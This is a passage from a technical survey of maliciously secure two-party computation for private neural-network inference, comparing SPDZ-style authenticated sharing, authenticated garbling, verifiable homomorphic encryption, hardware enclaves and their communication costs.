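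Faghihi Sereshgi's slides on the same protocol, *Efficient secure two-party computation secure against active adversary using Yao's Garbled Circuit*, explain how it keeps OT out of the proof. The garbler commits to all the labels it will offer. The evaluator then picks a random key for a message authentication code, and the garbler returns the code of every label, with a proof that the codes match the committed labels. The evaluator checks the labels it received through OT against these codes. A junk label would fail this check, and encoding the evaluator's input, as above, prevents the failure from revealing an input bit. Faghihi Sereshgi describes the protocol as the most communication-efficient of its time and competitive in computation.

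This is good evidence that proofs of garbling are practical for some tasks, and the split between preprocessing and online work would suit DELPHI. But a garbled circuit can be used safely on only one input, so the server would need a new proof for every ReLU in every inference. The proof also covers only what happens inside the circuit, so it can't show that the server's z came from the right matrix or limit the y that a malicious client enters.

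### Proving a homomorphic computation

Verifiable HE addresses step 2, where the client needs to know that the server did the right calculation on the client's ciphertext. In the standard approach, the server attaches a succinct proof, which is short and quick to check compared with the computation itself.

Cascudo, Costache and colleagues (2026) explain in *Batch, Pack, and Prove* why succinct proofs fit poorly with homomorphic encryption (HE). Succinct proofs work best with additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. HE works on polynomials with thousands of coefficients, modulo a product of several primes, and needs rounding steps to control the noise in a ciphertext. Rounding is hard to express as additions and multiplications. The polynomials are also large, at 100 to 600 KB each.

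The best current figures for neural networks are probably those of Cascudo and colleagues, who adapted CKKS, an HE scheme for approximate arithmetic, to make proofs easier. Their three test networks each have 30 inputs, two hidden layers and two outputs, with squaring in place of the ReLU. The middle network has hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons and about 3,000 weights. Proving that its values stayed within the required ranges took 2 minutes 47 seconds on one processor thread. For the largest network it took 5 minutes 54 seconds, whereas the previous method would have needed at least 80 minutes on up to 48 threads. A separate part of the proof, covering the circuit's structure, is about 160 MB.

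These figures omit some of the work. Cascudo and colleagues measured the range proofs in full but estimated the other components from their building blocks, and they left a full implementation of the verifier for later. However, each run classifies 4,096 inputs at once, so the time per input is below a tenth of a second for a client with that many inputs, but a client with one image doesn't benefit from this batching.

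Step 2 of a DELPHI-style protocol is simpler than these computations because the server multiplies ciphertexts only by numbers it knows. A proof for the same number of operations should therefore take less work. However, the server would have to prove every linear layer again for every inference without revealing L, and it would need a separate proof to link L to its online product.

Other HE schemes have similar problems. *Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026) reports that a general-purpose proof of one bootstrapping operation took nearly half an hour in TFHE, a scheme that works on small values. Bootstrapping removes the accumulated noise from a ciphertext. Much of the computation in the proof arises because HE software stores polynomials in two forms. Multiplication is fast on a list of the polynomial's values at chosen points, but checking that the noise is small requires the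 list of coefficients. The proof has to establish that both lists describe the same polynomial. Yeoh and colleagues compare them at a random point instead of retracing the conversion, and they report the first method to combine fast proving, fast verification and a small proof. Hybrid protocols don't need bootstrapping, but a proof about their ciphertexts also has to link the two forms.

A more efficient approach is to compute the proof itself under encryption. The server proves a statement about the hidden values, and the client decrypts the proof and checks it. Cascudo and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for approximate schemes such as CKKS and that a server can attack it by observing which proofs the client accepts. This is another selective-failure attack, but it uses rejected proofs instead of bad labels. Yeoh and colleagues say the attack leaks at least one bit of the plaintext.

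A formal guarantee of correctness doesn't necessarily prevent a scheme from leaking data through the client's rejections. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) defines a scheme as sound if the client rejects wrong outputs with overwhelming probability. The attacker in that definition has the evaluation keys but can't query the client's verification, so the definition doesn't cover what an attacker could learn from rejections.

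### Proofs of plaintext knowledge

Practical protocols do use zero-knowledge proofs, but for a much smaller statement. In a proof of plaintext knowledge, the client shows that it knows the number r inside its ciphertext Enc(r) and that it formed the ciphertext properly. Without this check, a client could put badly chosen noise into Enc(r) and perhaps learn about the weights from the noise in the server's reply.

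The proof needs no circuit because it uses the additive structure of the encryption directly. Write Enc(r; u) for the encryption of r with randomness u. The basic version has three messages:

1. The client picks a random r′ and u′ and sends Enc(r′; u′).
2. The server sends a random challenge e.
3. The client replies with t = r′ + e·r and v = u′ + e·u.

The server checks that Enc(t; v) equals Enc(r′; u′) + e·Enc(r; u). The server learns nothing about r, because r′ masks r in t. A client that could answer two different challenges e₁ and e₂ must know r, since subtracting the two values of t and dividing by e₁ − e₂ gives r. The simulator in a security proof extracts the client's input in the same way.

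Lattice-based HE, which GAZELLE and DELPHI use, complicates the proof because u must be small. The mask u′ must be much larger than u to hide it, so the server can verify only a looser bound on the noise, and the encryption needs larger parameters to tolerate noise up to that bound. Protocols limit this overhead by proving many ciphertexts at once.

Proofs of this type, called sigma protocols, can efficiently prove statements that match the arithmetic of the encryption, but Yeoh and colleagues note that they can't efficiently verify other relations. Checking the client in step 4 means verifying one of those other relations, since it concerns the individual bits of a decrypted number and their use in OT. A proof of plaintext knowledge therefore secures step 1 but not step 4, where protocols have to bind the client to y by other means, such as authentication codes.

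### Covert security and dual execution

A designer can also reduce overhead by accepting a weaker guarantee, such as covert security. With the improved form of cut-and-choose, an evaluator given s circuits catches a cheating garbler with probability 1 − 2^(−s+1). Eight circuits are enough for 99% and eleven for 99.9%, compared with 40 for full malicious security. The older majority method needed 24 circuits for 99%.

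This could deter a server with a reputation to lose, if the client can convince others of what it found. The guarantee has the same gaps as full cut-and-choose, so it doesn't protect the server from a client with a false y.

Dual execution takes only about twice the work of a semi-honest garbled circuit. The parties run the computation twice with their roles reversed, then use a small secure test to check that the two outputs are equal. A cheating garbler can't get a wrong result accepted, because the honest party garbled the other circuit correctly. But the cheater can garble another function g in place of the agreed function f. The test then reveals whether g and f give the same output on the honest party's input, so by choosing g the cheater can learn one bit of information of its choice about that input.

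In private inference, a test after every ReLU layer could leak a bit per layer, and a client can send many queries, so the total leak could be much larger than the one bit from a single computation on a short input. The SEEK attack, which needs only a label from each query, shows that such small leaks can together reveal the whole model. Dual execution also fails to stop the simpler attack, in which a client enters the same false y in both runs, gets two equal outputs and passes the test.

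### Aramis: hardware in place of proofs

Aramis follows the plan of Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson but replaces each proof with a signature from trusted hardware. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues presented it in *CRYPTFLOW* (2020) as part of the system of the same name, the predecessor of CrypTFlow2. Each party runs the protocol's code in an enclave, a protected area of its processor. The hardware first attests to the other parties which code it is running. The enclave then takes the party's input, computes and signs every outgoing message, and checks the signature on every incoming message. If a party tampers with a message on the way, the signature no longer matches and the recipient aborts.

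The hardware only has to run the code correctly and keep its signing key safe. It doesn't have to hide any other data, so a party may read everything else in its own enclave, including the random choices. This is safe because the underlying protocol is already secure against a semi-honest party, which sees the same data. Most earlier systems that combined secure computation with enclaves relied on the hardware to keep data secret.

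Kumar and colleagues tested Aramis on large image classifiers, using Intel's SGX enclaves over a fast local network. ResNet-50 took 25.9 seconds with semi-honest security and 75.4 seconds with Aramis, while DenseNet-121 took 36.0 and 112.9 seconds. Aramis therefore took about three times as long, with almost the same amount of communication. On four small networks for handwritten digits, Aramis was 10 to 46 times faster than a purely cryptographic protocol with malicious security in the same setting.

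These protocols have three parties, and at most one may be corrupt. Such protocols are usually much faster than two-party ones, so the times are little help in estimating how long a hardened DELPHI would take. Kumar and colleagues also applied Aramis to a two-party protocol, but only for small functions. The time to compare two 32-bit numbers, an operation similar to the comparison inside a ReLU, rose from 292 to 374 milliseconds, and the overhead in the five tests ranged from 25% to 54%.

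In principle, Aramis could protect every step of a DELPHI-style protocol. The client's enclave would decrypt y and enter it into the OT itself, and the server's enclave would use the same L throughout. Kumar and colleagues mention DELPHI and GAZELLE as candidates but didn't implement either. Memory would be a constraint, since their enclaves had at most 128 MB of protected memory, and they had to process ResNet-50 in pieces. DELPHI's server could also no longer use the GPU that speeds up its online phase, because SGX code runs on the CPU.

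The client would also need suitable hardware, and the server would have to trust a chip held by the party it suspects. Yeoh and colleagues warn that design problems in trusted hardware compromise its privacy and integrity guarantees. Aramis can tolerate a loss of privacy as long as the signing key stays secret. But a client that extracts the key from its own chip can sign any y, leaving the server no better protected than under the semi-honest protocol.

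## SPDZ-style protocols: authenticated arithmetic on shares

A client can extract the model from a DELPHI-style protocol because nothing forces it to use the shares it received. The SPDZ family, named after a 2012 protocol, constrains the client by attaching a secret tag to every shared value. These protocols protect whichever party is honest and can run any computation made of additions and multiplications. Their weakness is the amount of random material the parties must prepare in advance.

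### A tag on every value

In the original version, the parties calculate modulo a prime p, so every number except zero has an inverse. They hold additive shares of a random key α, which neither of them knows. For each value x in the computation, they hold shares of x and shares of the tag αx, a simple message authentication code (MAC). Together these are called authenticated shares.

The layer in the extraction attack has weight −3 and input 2, so its product is −6. With p = 101 and α = 37, the product's tag is 37·(−6) = −222, or 81 modulo 101. If the client adds 10 to its share to push the value through the ReLU, the value becomes 4, whose correct tag is 37·4 = 148, or 47 modulo 101. To hide the change, the client would have to shift its tag share by 47 − 81 = −34, or 67 modulo 101. This shift equals α·10 = 37·10 modulo 101, which the client can't calculate without α.

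In general, suppose the client shifts x by δ ≠ 0 and the tag by some ε. The new tag is correct only if

α(x + δ) = αx + ε, which means αδ = ε.

Because δ has an inverse, exactly one key satisfies this equation. The client's share of α gives no information about α, so all p keys are equally likely and the client succeeds with probability 1/p. That is about 1% in the toy example and less than 2^−40 for a prime of more than 40 bits. The value x cancels out of the equation, so whether the check fails doesn't depend on the secret, and an abort doesn't cause a selective failure.

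The parties check an opened value without revealing α, because anyone who knows α can forge tags. They open x by exchanging their shares of it, and each keeps its tag share secret. Let x′ be the opened value. Each party multiplies x′ by its share of α and subtracts the result from its tag share. The two differences add up to αx − αx′, which is zero if x′ is correct. Each party commits to its difference before seeing the other's, since otherwise the second party to reveal its difference could choose one that makes the sum zero.

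The parties can check thousands of opened values at once by combining them with random coefficients chosen after the values are opened. But they must check the intermediate values before opening the prediction. Otherwise, a cheating client would already have the altered scores when the check failed.

### Additions and multiplications

The sum of two values' tags is the tag of their sum, because αx + αy = α(x + y). The parties can therefore add shared values, or multiply them by public numbers, without sending anything, and a linear layer with public weights would require only these operations. In private inference the weights are secret, so the server has to secret-share them too, and each product of a weight and an activation becomes a multiplication of two shared values.

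For this the parties use up a multiplication triple, which consists of authenticated shares of random numbers A and B and of their product AB. To multiply L by x, they open L − A and x − B and calculate

Lx = AB + (L − A)B + (x − B)A + (L − A)(x − B).

Every term on the right is a shared value times an opened number, or an opened number alone, so each party can compute its share of the product and its tag share locally. With L = −3, x = 2, A = 10 and B = 4, the parties open −13 and −2 and get 40 − 52 − 20 + 26 = −6. The opened numbers reveal nothing about L and x because A and B mask them, and the tags expose a party that opens a false share. Each mask must hide only one secret, because masking two inputs with the same B would reveal the difference between them.

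### Making and checking triples

Each party picks its own shares of A and B at random. Two of the four products that make up AB involve a share from each party, so the parties need cryptography to compute them. One party can encrypt its share and let the other multiply it homomorphically, much as in step 2 of the DELPHI-style protocol, or the parties can use oblivious transfer. They create the tags by multiplying by α in the same way. Cheon, Kim and Lee (2021) divide the SPDZ family into protocols that use HE, such as SPDZ and Overdrive, and protocols that use oblivious transfer, such as MASCOT and SPDZ2k.

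A cheater could still cause a wrong product, so the parties sacrifice one triple to check another. Given triples (A, B, C) and (A′, B′, C′), they pick a random number t, open u = tA − A′ and w = B − B′, and test whether

tC − C′ − uB′ − wA′ − uw = 0.

If C is wrong by e and C′ by e′, the left side equals te − e′. When e isn't zero, only one value of t makes this zero, so the bad triple passes with probability 1/p. The parties then throw the second triple away, which they can do because a triple contains only random numbers.

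Overdrive (Keller, Pastro and Rotaru, 2018) was the generic baseline that MUSE outperformed in 2021. It makes triples with HE and proofs of plaintext knowledge. One of its two variants replaces the parties' separate proofs with a single joint proof, which helps less with two parties than with large groups because each party has only one other proof to check.

### Arithmetic modulo a power of two

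Processors calculate natively modulo 2^32 or 2^64. A power-of-two modulus also suits private neural network inference, which stores fractions as scaled integers. Multiplying two of these integers doubles the number of fractional bits, and the parties must then remove the excess, which is much easier when it only means dropping bits.

But the proof of the detection bound needs δ to have an inverse, and even numbers have none modulo 2^k. If δ = 2^(k−1), an error in the top bit, then αδ is 0 modulo 2^k whenever α is even. A client that leaves the tag unchanged therefore escapes detection with probability 1/2, as Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security*. The top bit is also the sign bit, which a ReLU tests. In 8-bit arithmetic, adding 128 turns −6 into 122, which passes through the ReLU, and subtracting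 128 afterwards restores −6. A plain tag would therefore fail to detect a version of the extraction attack half the time.

*SPDZ2k*, by Cramer, Damgård and colleagues (2018), repairs the tags with s extra bits. The parties keep shares and tags modulo 2^(k+s), choose α at random from the s-bit numbers, and rely only on the lowest k bits of each value. An error that changes those bits has the form δ = 2^v·u, where u is odd and v is at most k − 1. To hide the error, the client needs a tag shift ε with αδ = ε modulo 2^(k+s). Dividing by 2^v and then by u, which has an inverse because it is odd, determines α modulo 2^(k+s−v). This modulus is at least 2^(s+1), so at most one s-bit α satisfies the equation, and the client succeeds with probability at most 2^−s.

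Batching the checks weakens the bound to about 2^(−s + log₂(s+1)), so ρ = 40 requires about 46 extra bits. The parties also add a random multiple of 2^k to a value before opening it, because the extra bits could otherwise leak information about earlier steps.

The simpler arithmetic saves more time than the larger numbers add. In *New Primitives for Actively-Secure MPC over Rings*, Damgård, Escudero and colleagues found that multiplications and comparisons ran 4 to 6 times faster online than in SPDZ. Their preprocessing, which relies on oblivious transfer, was nearly as fast as Overdrive's on a local network but several times slower over a long-distance one. *Overdrive2k*, by Orsini, Smart and Vercauteren (2019), later adapted Overdrive's use of HE to arithmetic modulo 2^k.

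### Linear layers and matrix triples

A single prediction often takes hundreds of millions of multiplications, so Dalskov (2020) warns in *Cats or Croissants?* that two-party protocols may require too many resources to be practical for inference. With ordinary triples, multiplying an h×m matrix by an m×w matrix uses hmw triples and opens 2hmw numbers.

A matrix triple reduces both counts. It consists of random matrices A and B, the same sizes as the two factors, and their product AB. The formula for multiplying with a triple works unchanged on matrices, as long as the order of the factors stays the same. The parties open only hm + mw numbers. For two 128×128 matrices, one matrix triple replaces about 2.1 million ordinary ones, and the number of openings falls from 4.2 million to 32,768.

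The parties save only about half of the online communication when a fully connected layer processes a single input, because they still have to open all of L − A. But L stays the same between queries, so they can reuse A and L − A and prepare a new B and AB for each input. They then open only the m numbers in x − B for each query.

*Maliciously Secure Matrix Multiplication with Applications to Private Deep Learning*, by Chen, Kim and colleagues (2020), generates matrix triples directly with HE, so the traffic depends on the sizes of the matrices. Computing AB from ordinary triples would make the traffic grow with the number of multiplications.

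### Comparisons for the ReLU

A ReLU depends on whether a shared x is negative. In the usual method, the parties prepare a random r that they hold both as a shared number and as separately shared bits. They open c = x + r and compare it with r. If x = −6 and r = 100, then c = 94, which is smaller than r, so x is negative. The comparison is wrong only if x + r falls below zero or reaches the modulus and wraps around, which is rare when |x| is small compared with the modulus.

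Since r must stay secret, the parties compare c with the shared bits of r in a Boolean circuit of 2k − 2 AND gates. Each gate uses a triple of shared bits and two openings. In SPDZ2k, a share of a single bit takes s + 1 bits, so with k = s = 64 each party sends 130 bits per gate, or about 2 KB per comparison. The gates also depend on one another, so the parties need about log₂ k = 6 rounds of messages, which is slow over a long-distance connection. Function secret sharing, which CRISP uses, avoids most of this interaction.

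### MD-ML and MD-SONIC

The protocols of Damgård and colleagues were too slow for large networks. *MD-ML* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a measurement in which they took 277 times as long on MobileNet, a compact image classifier, as a protocol in which most parties are honest. MD-ML moves most of the openings into preprocessing, where the parties choose a mask λ for every value in the network and open A − λ. Online, both parties know x + λ, so they can add A − λ to get x + A, the masked input that the triple needs, without sending anything. They only have to open the masked result.

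For a dot product of length m, the parties add up all the products first and open one number instead of 2m. They can also cut off the excess fractional bits without sending another message, because they have prepared the mask in both its full and its shortened form.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two-party online phases of MD-ML and the earlier protocols on a local network (10 Gbit/s bandwidth, 0.1 ms round-trip time) and a long-distance network (100 Mbit/s, 100 ms).

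| Network and images | Protocol | Local | Long-distance | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST digits | Damgård and colleagues | 0.27 s | 96 s | 19 MB |
| | MD-ML | 0.08 s | 9.8 s | 9.5 MB |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Damgård and colleagues | 6.8 s | 3,255 s | 2.4 GB |
| | MD-ML | 0.82 s | 35 s | 0.24 GB |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Damgård and colleagues | 81 s | 29,785 s | 31 GB |
| | MD-ML | 7.4 s | 189 s | 1.3 GB |
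| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | MD-ML | 26 s | 363 s | 4.2 GB |

The gains are largest where linear layers dominate. MD-ML's comparisons use slightly more traffic than the earlier ones (132 MB instead of 118.5 MB for 65,536 values), so LeNet's traffic fell by only half.

MD-ML doesn't reduce preprocessing, because it still uses an ordinary triple for every product. Yuan and colleagues report preprocessing time and traffic for building blocks but not for whole networks. Preprocessing a dot product of length 65,536 took 8.1 seconds on the local network, 284 seconds on the long-distance one and 1.27 GB of traffic, somewhat more than with the earlier protocols. At the same rate, a network with 100 million multiplications would need about 1.9 TB per inference, which would take 3.4 hours locally or five days over the long-distance connection. Comparisons would add to this. A batch of 1,024 took 165 MB,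 so 100,000 ReLUs would need about 16 GB, compared with the 640 MB estimated earlier for a single set of semi-honest garbled circuits. An online time of a few seconds is therefore a poor guide to how many queries a service could answer in a day.

MD-SONIC (2025) reduces the online traffic of the comparisons. Wang and colleagues describe it as a combination of SPDZ2k shares for arithmetic with a more compact kind of authenticated share for bits, taken from an earlier protocol called TinyOT. They ran it alongside MD-ML and their own protocol, which relies on a helper:

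| Online phase | MD-ML | MD-SONIC | With a helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST: local / long-distance | 2.2 / 5.3 s | 1.7 / 3.5 s | 0.7 / 1.9 s |
| Traffic | 19 MB | 0.48 MB | 0.39 MB |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10: local / long-distance | 11.5 / 21.5 s | 7.6 / 11.1 s | 3.3 / 8.3 s |
| Traffic | 104 MB | 2.3 MB | 22 MB |
| AlexNet, ImageNet: local / long-distance | 417 / 634 s | 324 / 344 s | 62 / 113 s |
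| Traffic | 2,688 MB | 68 MB | 70 MB |

In all six of Wang and colleagues' tests, MD-SONIC sent 34 to 45 times less data than MD-ML but was less than twice as fast, probably because local computation was the bottleneck in this set-up. The times are useful only for comparing the three protocols with one another. For AlexNet on ImageNet, MD-ML took 417 seconds here on a simulated local network and 7.4 seconds in its developers' own test, a far larger gap than the difference in network delay would suggest. Wang and colleagues compare only the online phases of whole networks, so their results don't show whether MD-SONIC's preprocessing is more efficient.

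### What a helper saves

Wang and colleagues add a third party that acts as a dealer. It has no input, follows the protocol and doesn't collude with the other two. Because it knows all the masks λ, it can multiply two of them and hand out authenticated shares of the product, so the parties don't need homomorphic encryption, oblivious transfer or sacrificed triples.

Each multiplication with truncation requires sending five numbers during preprocessing, or 80 bytes at the 128-bit size that Wang and colleagues use. MD-ML's preprocessing took 162 MB for 1,024 such operations, or about 158 KB each, roughly 2,000 times as much. The helper also ensures fairness, meaning that either both parties get their results or neither does, by releasing the masks on the output only after the tag check succeeds.

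The helper-assisted protocol's online speed-up in the table also comes from replacing each ReLU with a polynomial of degree 4, which needs two rounds of messages and no comparison. The server has to retrain its network for this. Earlier training methods lost 2 to 5 percentage points of accuracy, but Wang and colleagues stayed within 0.5 points of the original networks by training the new network to imitate the old one. They argue that their speed-up reflects better protocols and not just a weaker threat model. Comparing their results with those of MD-ML and MD-SONIC can't settle this, because those two protocols computed exact ReLUs.

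The helper has to be independent of both parties, because each party knows x + λ for every value in the network and could recover all the intermediate values if it obtained the masks. Wang and colleagues suggest a cloud provider for the role and consider this assumption no stronger than the trust that customers already place in one. But if the model's owner also rents its server from that provider, one company could see both the masks and the masked values.

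A third party can also take part in the computation itself. Brüggemann, Schick and colleagues extend MUSE and SIMC to three parties in two protocols called Auxiliator and Socium. Only one party may be malicious, and the protocols fix in advance which one, as MUSE and SIMC do with the client. With three parties the cheater is in the minority, which avoids the high overhead of two-party protocols.

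## Authenticated garbling

SPDZ-style protocols need several rounds of messages for every comparison. A garbled circuit takes a fixed number of messages however deep the computation is, but a malicious garbler can corrupt it. Authenticated garbling prevents this by tagging the bits inside the circuit. It needs only one garbled circuit, and for Boolean circuits its communication is now close to that of semi-honest garbling.

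### Masks that neither party knows

In an ordinary garbled circuit, every wire has a secret random bit called its mask. If a wire has value x and mask m_x, the evaluator sees only the masked value x̂ = x ⊕ m_x, where ⊕ is XOR. The evaluator uses the masked values on a gate's two input wires to choose which of the gate's four rows to decrypt.

The garbler chooses the masks, so it can carry out a selective failure attack. If it corrupts the row for x̂ = 0 and ŷ = 0 in one gate and the evaluator aborts, the garbler learns that both masked values were 0 and therefore that the real values were m_x and m_y.

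*Authenticated Garbling and Efficient Maliciously Secure Two-Party Computation* (Wang, Ranellucci and Katz, 2017) prevents this by splitting each mask into two random bits, one for each party, whose XOR is the mask. The garbler still learns from an abort which row the evaluator used, but that row depends on random bits the garbler doesn't know, so it reveals nothing about x and y.

A garbler that doesn't know the masks can't write the truth table by itself, so the parties have to build the table together.

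### One AND gate

Take an AND gate with inputs x and y and output z, and let the masks be m_x = 1, m_y = 0 and m_z = 1. The full table would be:

| Row (x̂, ŷ) | Real inputs (x, y) | z = x AND y | ẑ = z ⊕ m_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

If x and y are both 1, the evaluator holds the masked values 0 and 1. The second row gives it ẑ = 0, which stands for z = 1.

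Neither party may see the whole table. For each row, the garbler holds a bit r and the evaluator a bit s, with r ⊕ s = ẑ. They calculate these bits from their shares of the masks. In the row for x̂ = u and ŷ = v,

ẑ = (u ⊕ m_x)(v ⊕ m_y) ⊕ m_z = uv ⊕ u·m_y ⊕ v·m_x ⊕ m_x·m_y ⊕ m_z.

Because u and v are public, each party can XOR its own shares without sending anything. The only product of two secrets is m_x·m_y, and the parties prepare shares of it in advance with a multiplication triple for bits.

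The tags stop the garbler from changing r. Each party has its own secret key, Δ_G for the garbler and Δ_E for the evaluator, whereas in SPDZ the parties share one key. For every bit r that the garbler holds, the evaluator holds a random string K[r], and the garbler holds the tag M[r] = K[r] ⊕ r·Δ_E. To claim the opposite bit, the garbler would have to guess Δ_E, and a guess succeeds with probability 2^−40 if the key has 40 bits. The garbler's key authenticates the evaluator's bits in the same way.

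The garbler encrypts each row under the two input labels that belong to it. The evaluator then processes the gate as follows:

1. It decrypts the row for its masked values and obtains r, M[r] and the garbler's share of the output label.
2. It checks that M[r] = K[r] ⊕ r·Δ_E and aborts if this is false.
3. It computes ẑ = r ⊕ s and combines the two shares of the output label.

The shares of the output label need no extra preparation. In modern garbling the two labels of every wire differ by the same secret string, which lets the parties handle XOR gates without communication. Wang and colleagues use Δ_G as that string. If L₀ is the label for ẑ = 0, the label for any ẑ is

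L₀ ⊕ ẑ·Δ_G = (L₀ ⊕ r·Δ_G ⊕ K[s]) ⊕ M[s].

The garbler knows everything in the brackets, and the evaluator already holds M[s] as the tag on its own bit.

If the garbler flips r in the second row of the example, the evaluator's check fails, and the garbler learns that x̂ = 0 and ŷ = 1. With ordinary garbling it could then subtract the masks and find that x and y were both 1, but here it can't. The labels don't need tags, because a false label only causes an abort, which is also independent of the inputs.

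Once the evaluator's inputs are known, they no longer need oblivious transfer. The garbler reveals its share of the mask on an input wire, along with the share's tag. The evaluator sends its masked input bit, and the garbler returns the label for that bit. Since the masked bit is random, the garbler can't mount a selective-failure attack by sending a bad label.

### Communication per AND gate

Preparing the authenticated bits and triples takes the most work. In the 2017 protocol, the parties make triples with oblivious transfer and then combine several into one, so that a party who tampered with some of them learns nothing from the result. On a local network, one AES encryption took 16.6 milliseconds in total, compared with 2.1 for semi-honest garbling and 42 for the best cut-and-choose protocol. SHA-256, a larger circuit, took 157 milliseconds, compared with 9.6 for semi-honest garbling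 and 434 for cut-and-choose. The online phase took 0.9 milliseconds for AES and 9.3 for SHA-256. These times exclude about 20 milliseconds of initial oblivious transfers.

A 2018 successor made the garbled circuit itself almost as small as a semi-honest one. Yang and colleagues attribute the reduction to two changes. The first adapts half-gates to masks that neither party knows, which cuts the encrypted labels from 4λ to 2λ + 1 bits per gate. The second removes the tags from the rows, which had taken another 4ρ bits. Instead, the evaluator sends the garbler all the masked values, and the parties check in one batch that every AND gate has the right output. With λ = 128 and ρ = 40, the garbled gate shrank from 672 bits to 257. Preprocessing still took several times as many bits.

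*Authenticated Garbling from Simple Correlations* (Dittmer, Ishai and colleagues, 2022) reduced the preprocessing by using fewer random bits for the evaluator's masks. A malicious garbler can learn about masked values only by corrupting rows and seeing whether the evaluator aborts. Each corruption is a guess that is wrong half the time, so a garbler that makes more than about 40 guesses will almost certainly cause an abort. The evaluator's mask bits therefore need to look independent only in small groups. The evaluator can use a public matrix to expand a short random string into all the mask bits, and the parties need to multiply the garbler's bits only by the short string.

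They make most of these products with vector oblivious linear evaluation (VOLE), in which one party receives a number β and a list v = aβ + c, and the other receives the lists a and c. After a short exchange, both parties can expand their lists from small seeds without further communication.

However, the 2018 check can't be used with the shorter masks, because a garbler that saw all the masked values could XOR together a set in which the evaluator's mask bits cancel, and learn something about the real values. Dittmer and colleagues therefore returned to putting tags, which take 3ρ bits, inside the garbled gate.

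Yang and colleagues removed most of the remaining overhead in 2023. They authenticate certain bits under the product of both parties' keys, so that neither party can change them. This reduces one-way preprocessing from 5ρ + 1 bits per gate (201 for ρ = 40) to 2. Their first variant runs the circuit twice, swapping the parties' roles for the second run, and compares the real value on every wire to prevent the one-bit leak of ordinary dual execution. The second variant runs the circuit once and adds a tag check of about ρ bits per gate.

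In the next table, "one-way" means traffic in the busier direction and "two-way" means traffic in both directions. The 2017 figures and the first 2018 figures come from Dittmer and colleagues, who express them as multiples of a half-gates circuit.

| Protocol | One-way bits per AND gate | Two-way bits per AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Half-gates (semi-honest) | 2λ = 256 | 2λ = 256 |
| 2017 protocol | about 2,800 | – |
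| 2018 protocol, two versions | about 2,000 and 2,500 | – |
| 2018 protocol with newer preprocessing | 5λ + 7 = 647 | 8λ + 14 = 1,038 |
| Dittmer and colleagues, VOLE only | 2λ + 8ρ + 1 = 577 | 2λ + 8ρ + 5 = 581 |
| Dittmer and colleagues, VOLE and triples | 2λ + 2ρ + 2 = 338 | 2λ + 4ρ + 2 = 418 |
| Yang and colleagues, first variant | 2λ + 5 = 261 | 4λ + 10 = 522 |
| Yang and colleagues, second variant | – | 2λ + ρ + 5 = 301 |

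For the earlier example of 100,000 ReLUs (20 million AND gates), the first 2023 variant sends about 650 MB in each direction and the second sends about 750 MB in total, compared with 640 MB for half-gates.

The better variant depends on the connection. If data can flow both ways at full speed, the first should take about as long to transmit as half-gates. In private inference, though, the client would have to garble a circuit too and upload 650 MB, and many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. The second variant is probably better for clients on those connections.

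Reducing communication also increases computation. Dittmer and colleagues estimate that generating a million VOLE entries takes about 0.05 seconds, and a million triples about 10 seconds. Their protocol with triples needs triples that carry tags for both parties, which take roughly twice the work. Generating them for the 20 million AND gates in the example would take about 400 seconds, although several cores can divide this work and do it in advance.

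Rosulek and Roy's *Three Halves Make a Whole* also improved the semi-honest baseline, reducing the communication for an AND gate to 1.5λ + 5 bits, or 197 bits at λ = 128, by splitting the labels in half and working on the halves separately. The second 2023 variant needs about 50% more communication than this baseline, compared with 18% more than the previous one. Dittmer and colleagues hoped to authenticate Rosulek and Roy's scheme as well, but noted that the garbler would have to randomise and encrypt information that authenticated garbling hides from it.

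### Tensor gates

Garbling can handle some structured computations more efficiently than one AND gate at a time. A tensor gate multiplies every bit of an n-bit vector by every bit of an m-bit vector, which would take nm AND gates. *One Hot Garbling* (Heath and Kolesnikov, 2021) presents a semi-honest scheme in which the communication for this gate grows with n + m instead, and multiplying binary matrices takes less than a sixth as much communication as before.

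*Authenticated Garbling with Tensor Gates* (Khambhati, Vural and colleagues, 2025) extends it to malicious security with two protocols. The first keeps the garbled circuit as small as the semi-honest one and puts all the overhead into preprocessing. It relies only on a suitable hash function and a few initial oblivious transfers. The second uses compressed preprocessing, as Dittmer and colleagues do, to minimise the total overhead.

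A tensor gate takes only short inputs, with length on the order of log λ, so the parties must split a larger product into many small tiles. This limits the saving to a factor on the order of log λ, and log₂ λ is only 7 when λ = 128. Khambhati and colleagues report lower communication and running time for integer and matrix multiplication, the operations a linear layer needs.

### One bit per gate

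*Garbled Circuits with 1 Bit per Gate*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, presents BitGC, a semi-honest scheme that replaces most of the garbled circuit with homomorphic encryption. The garbler sends an encrypted random seed, which both parties expand under encryption into a random bit for every wire. The garbler then sends one bit per gate to correct these random bits so that they form a working garbled circuit.

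*Authenticated BitGC for Actively Secure Rate-One 2PC* (2025), by the same team, makes BitGC secure against malicious parties. The parties hold shares of the secret that separates the two labels of each wire, so neither knows it alone. After evaluating the circuit, they use the ciphertexts as commitments to check every gate. This adds at most one bit of communication per gate, for a total of at most 2, compared with 301 bits per AND gate in the second 2023 variant. The figures aren't directly comparable, because BitGC's count includes XOR gates, which need no communication in half-gates.

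This small size depends on stronger assumptions. Half-gates needs only a suitable hash function, but authenticated BitGC relies on the hardness of ring learning with errors, a lattice problem that underlies much of homomorphic encryption. It also assumes the encryption stays secure when the encrypted data depends on the secret key. A follow-up listed by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025) can avoid the second assumption, but its garbled circuits then grow with the depth of the computation.

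Computation time is a larger obstacle. *BitGC Made (More) Efficient* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) optimised the semi-honest version, making XOR gates free and using 5 bits per AND gate. Garbling an AES circuit still took 2 minutes on one processor core and produced 4 KB of output. The AND gates alone take up 4 KB at 5 bits each, so the reported size seems to leave out the encrypted seed.

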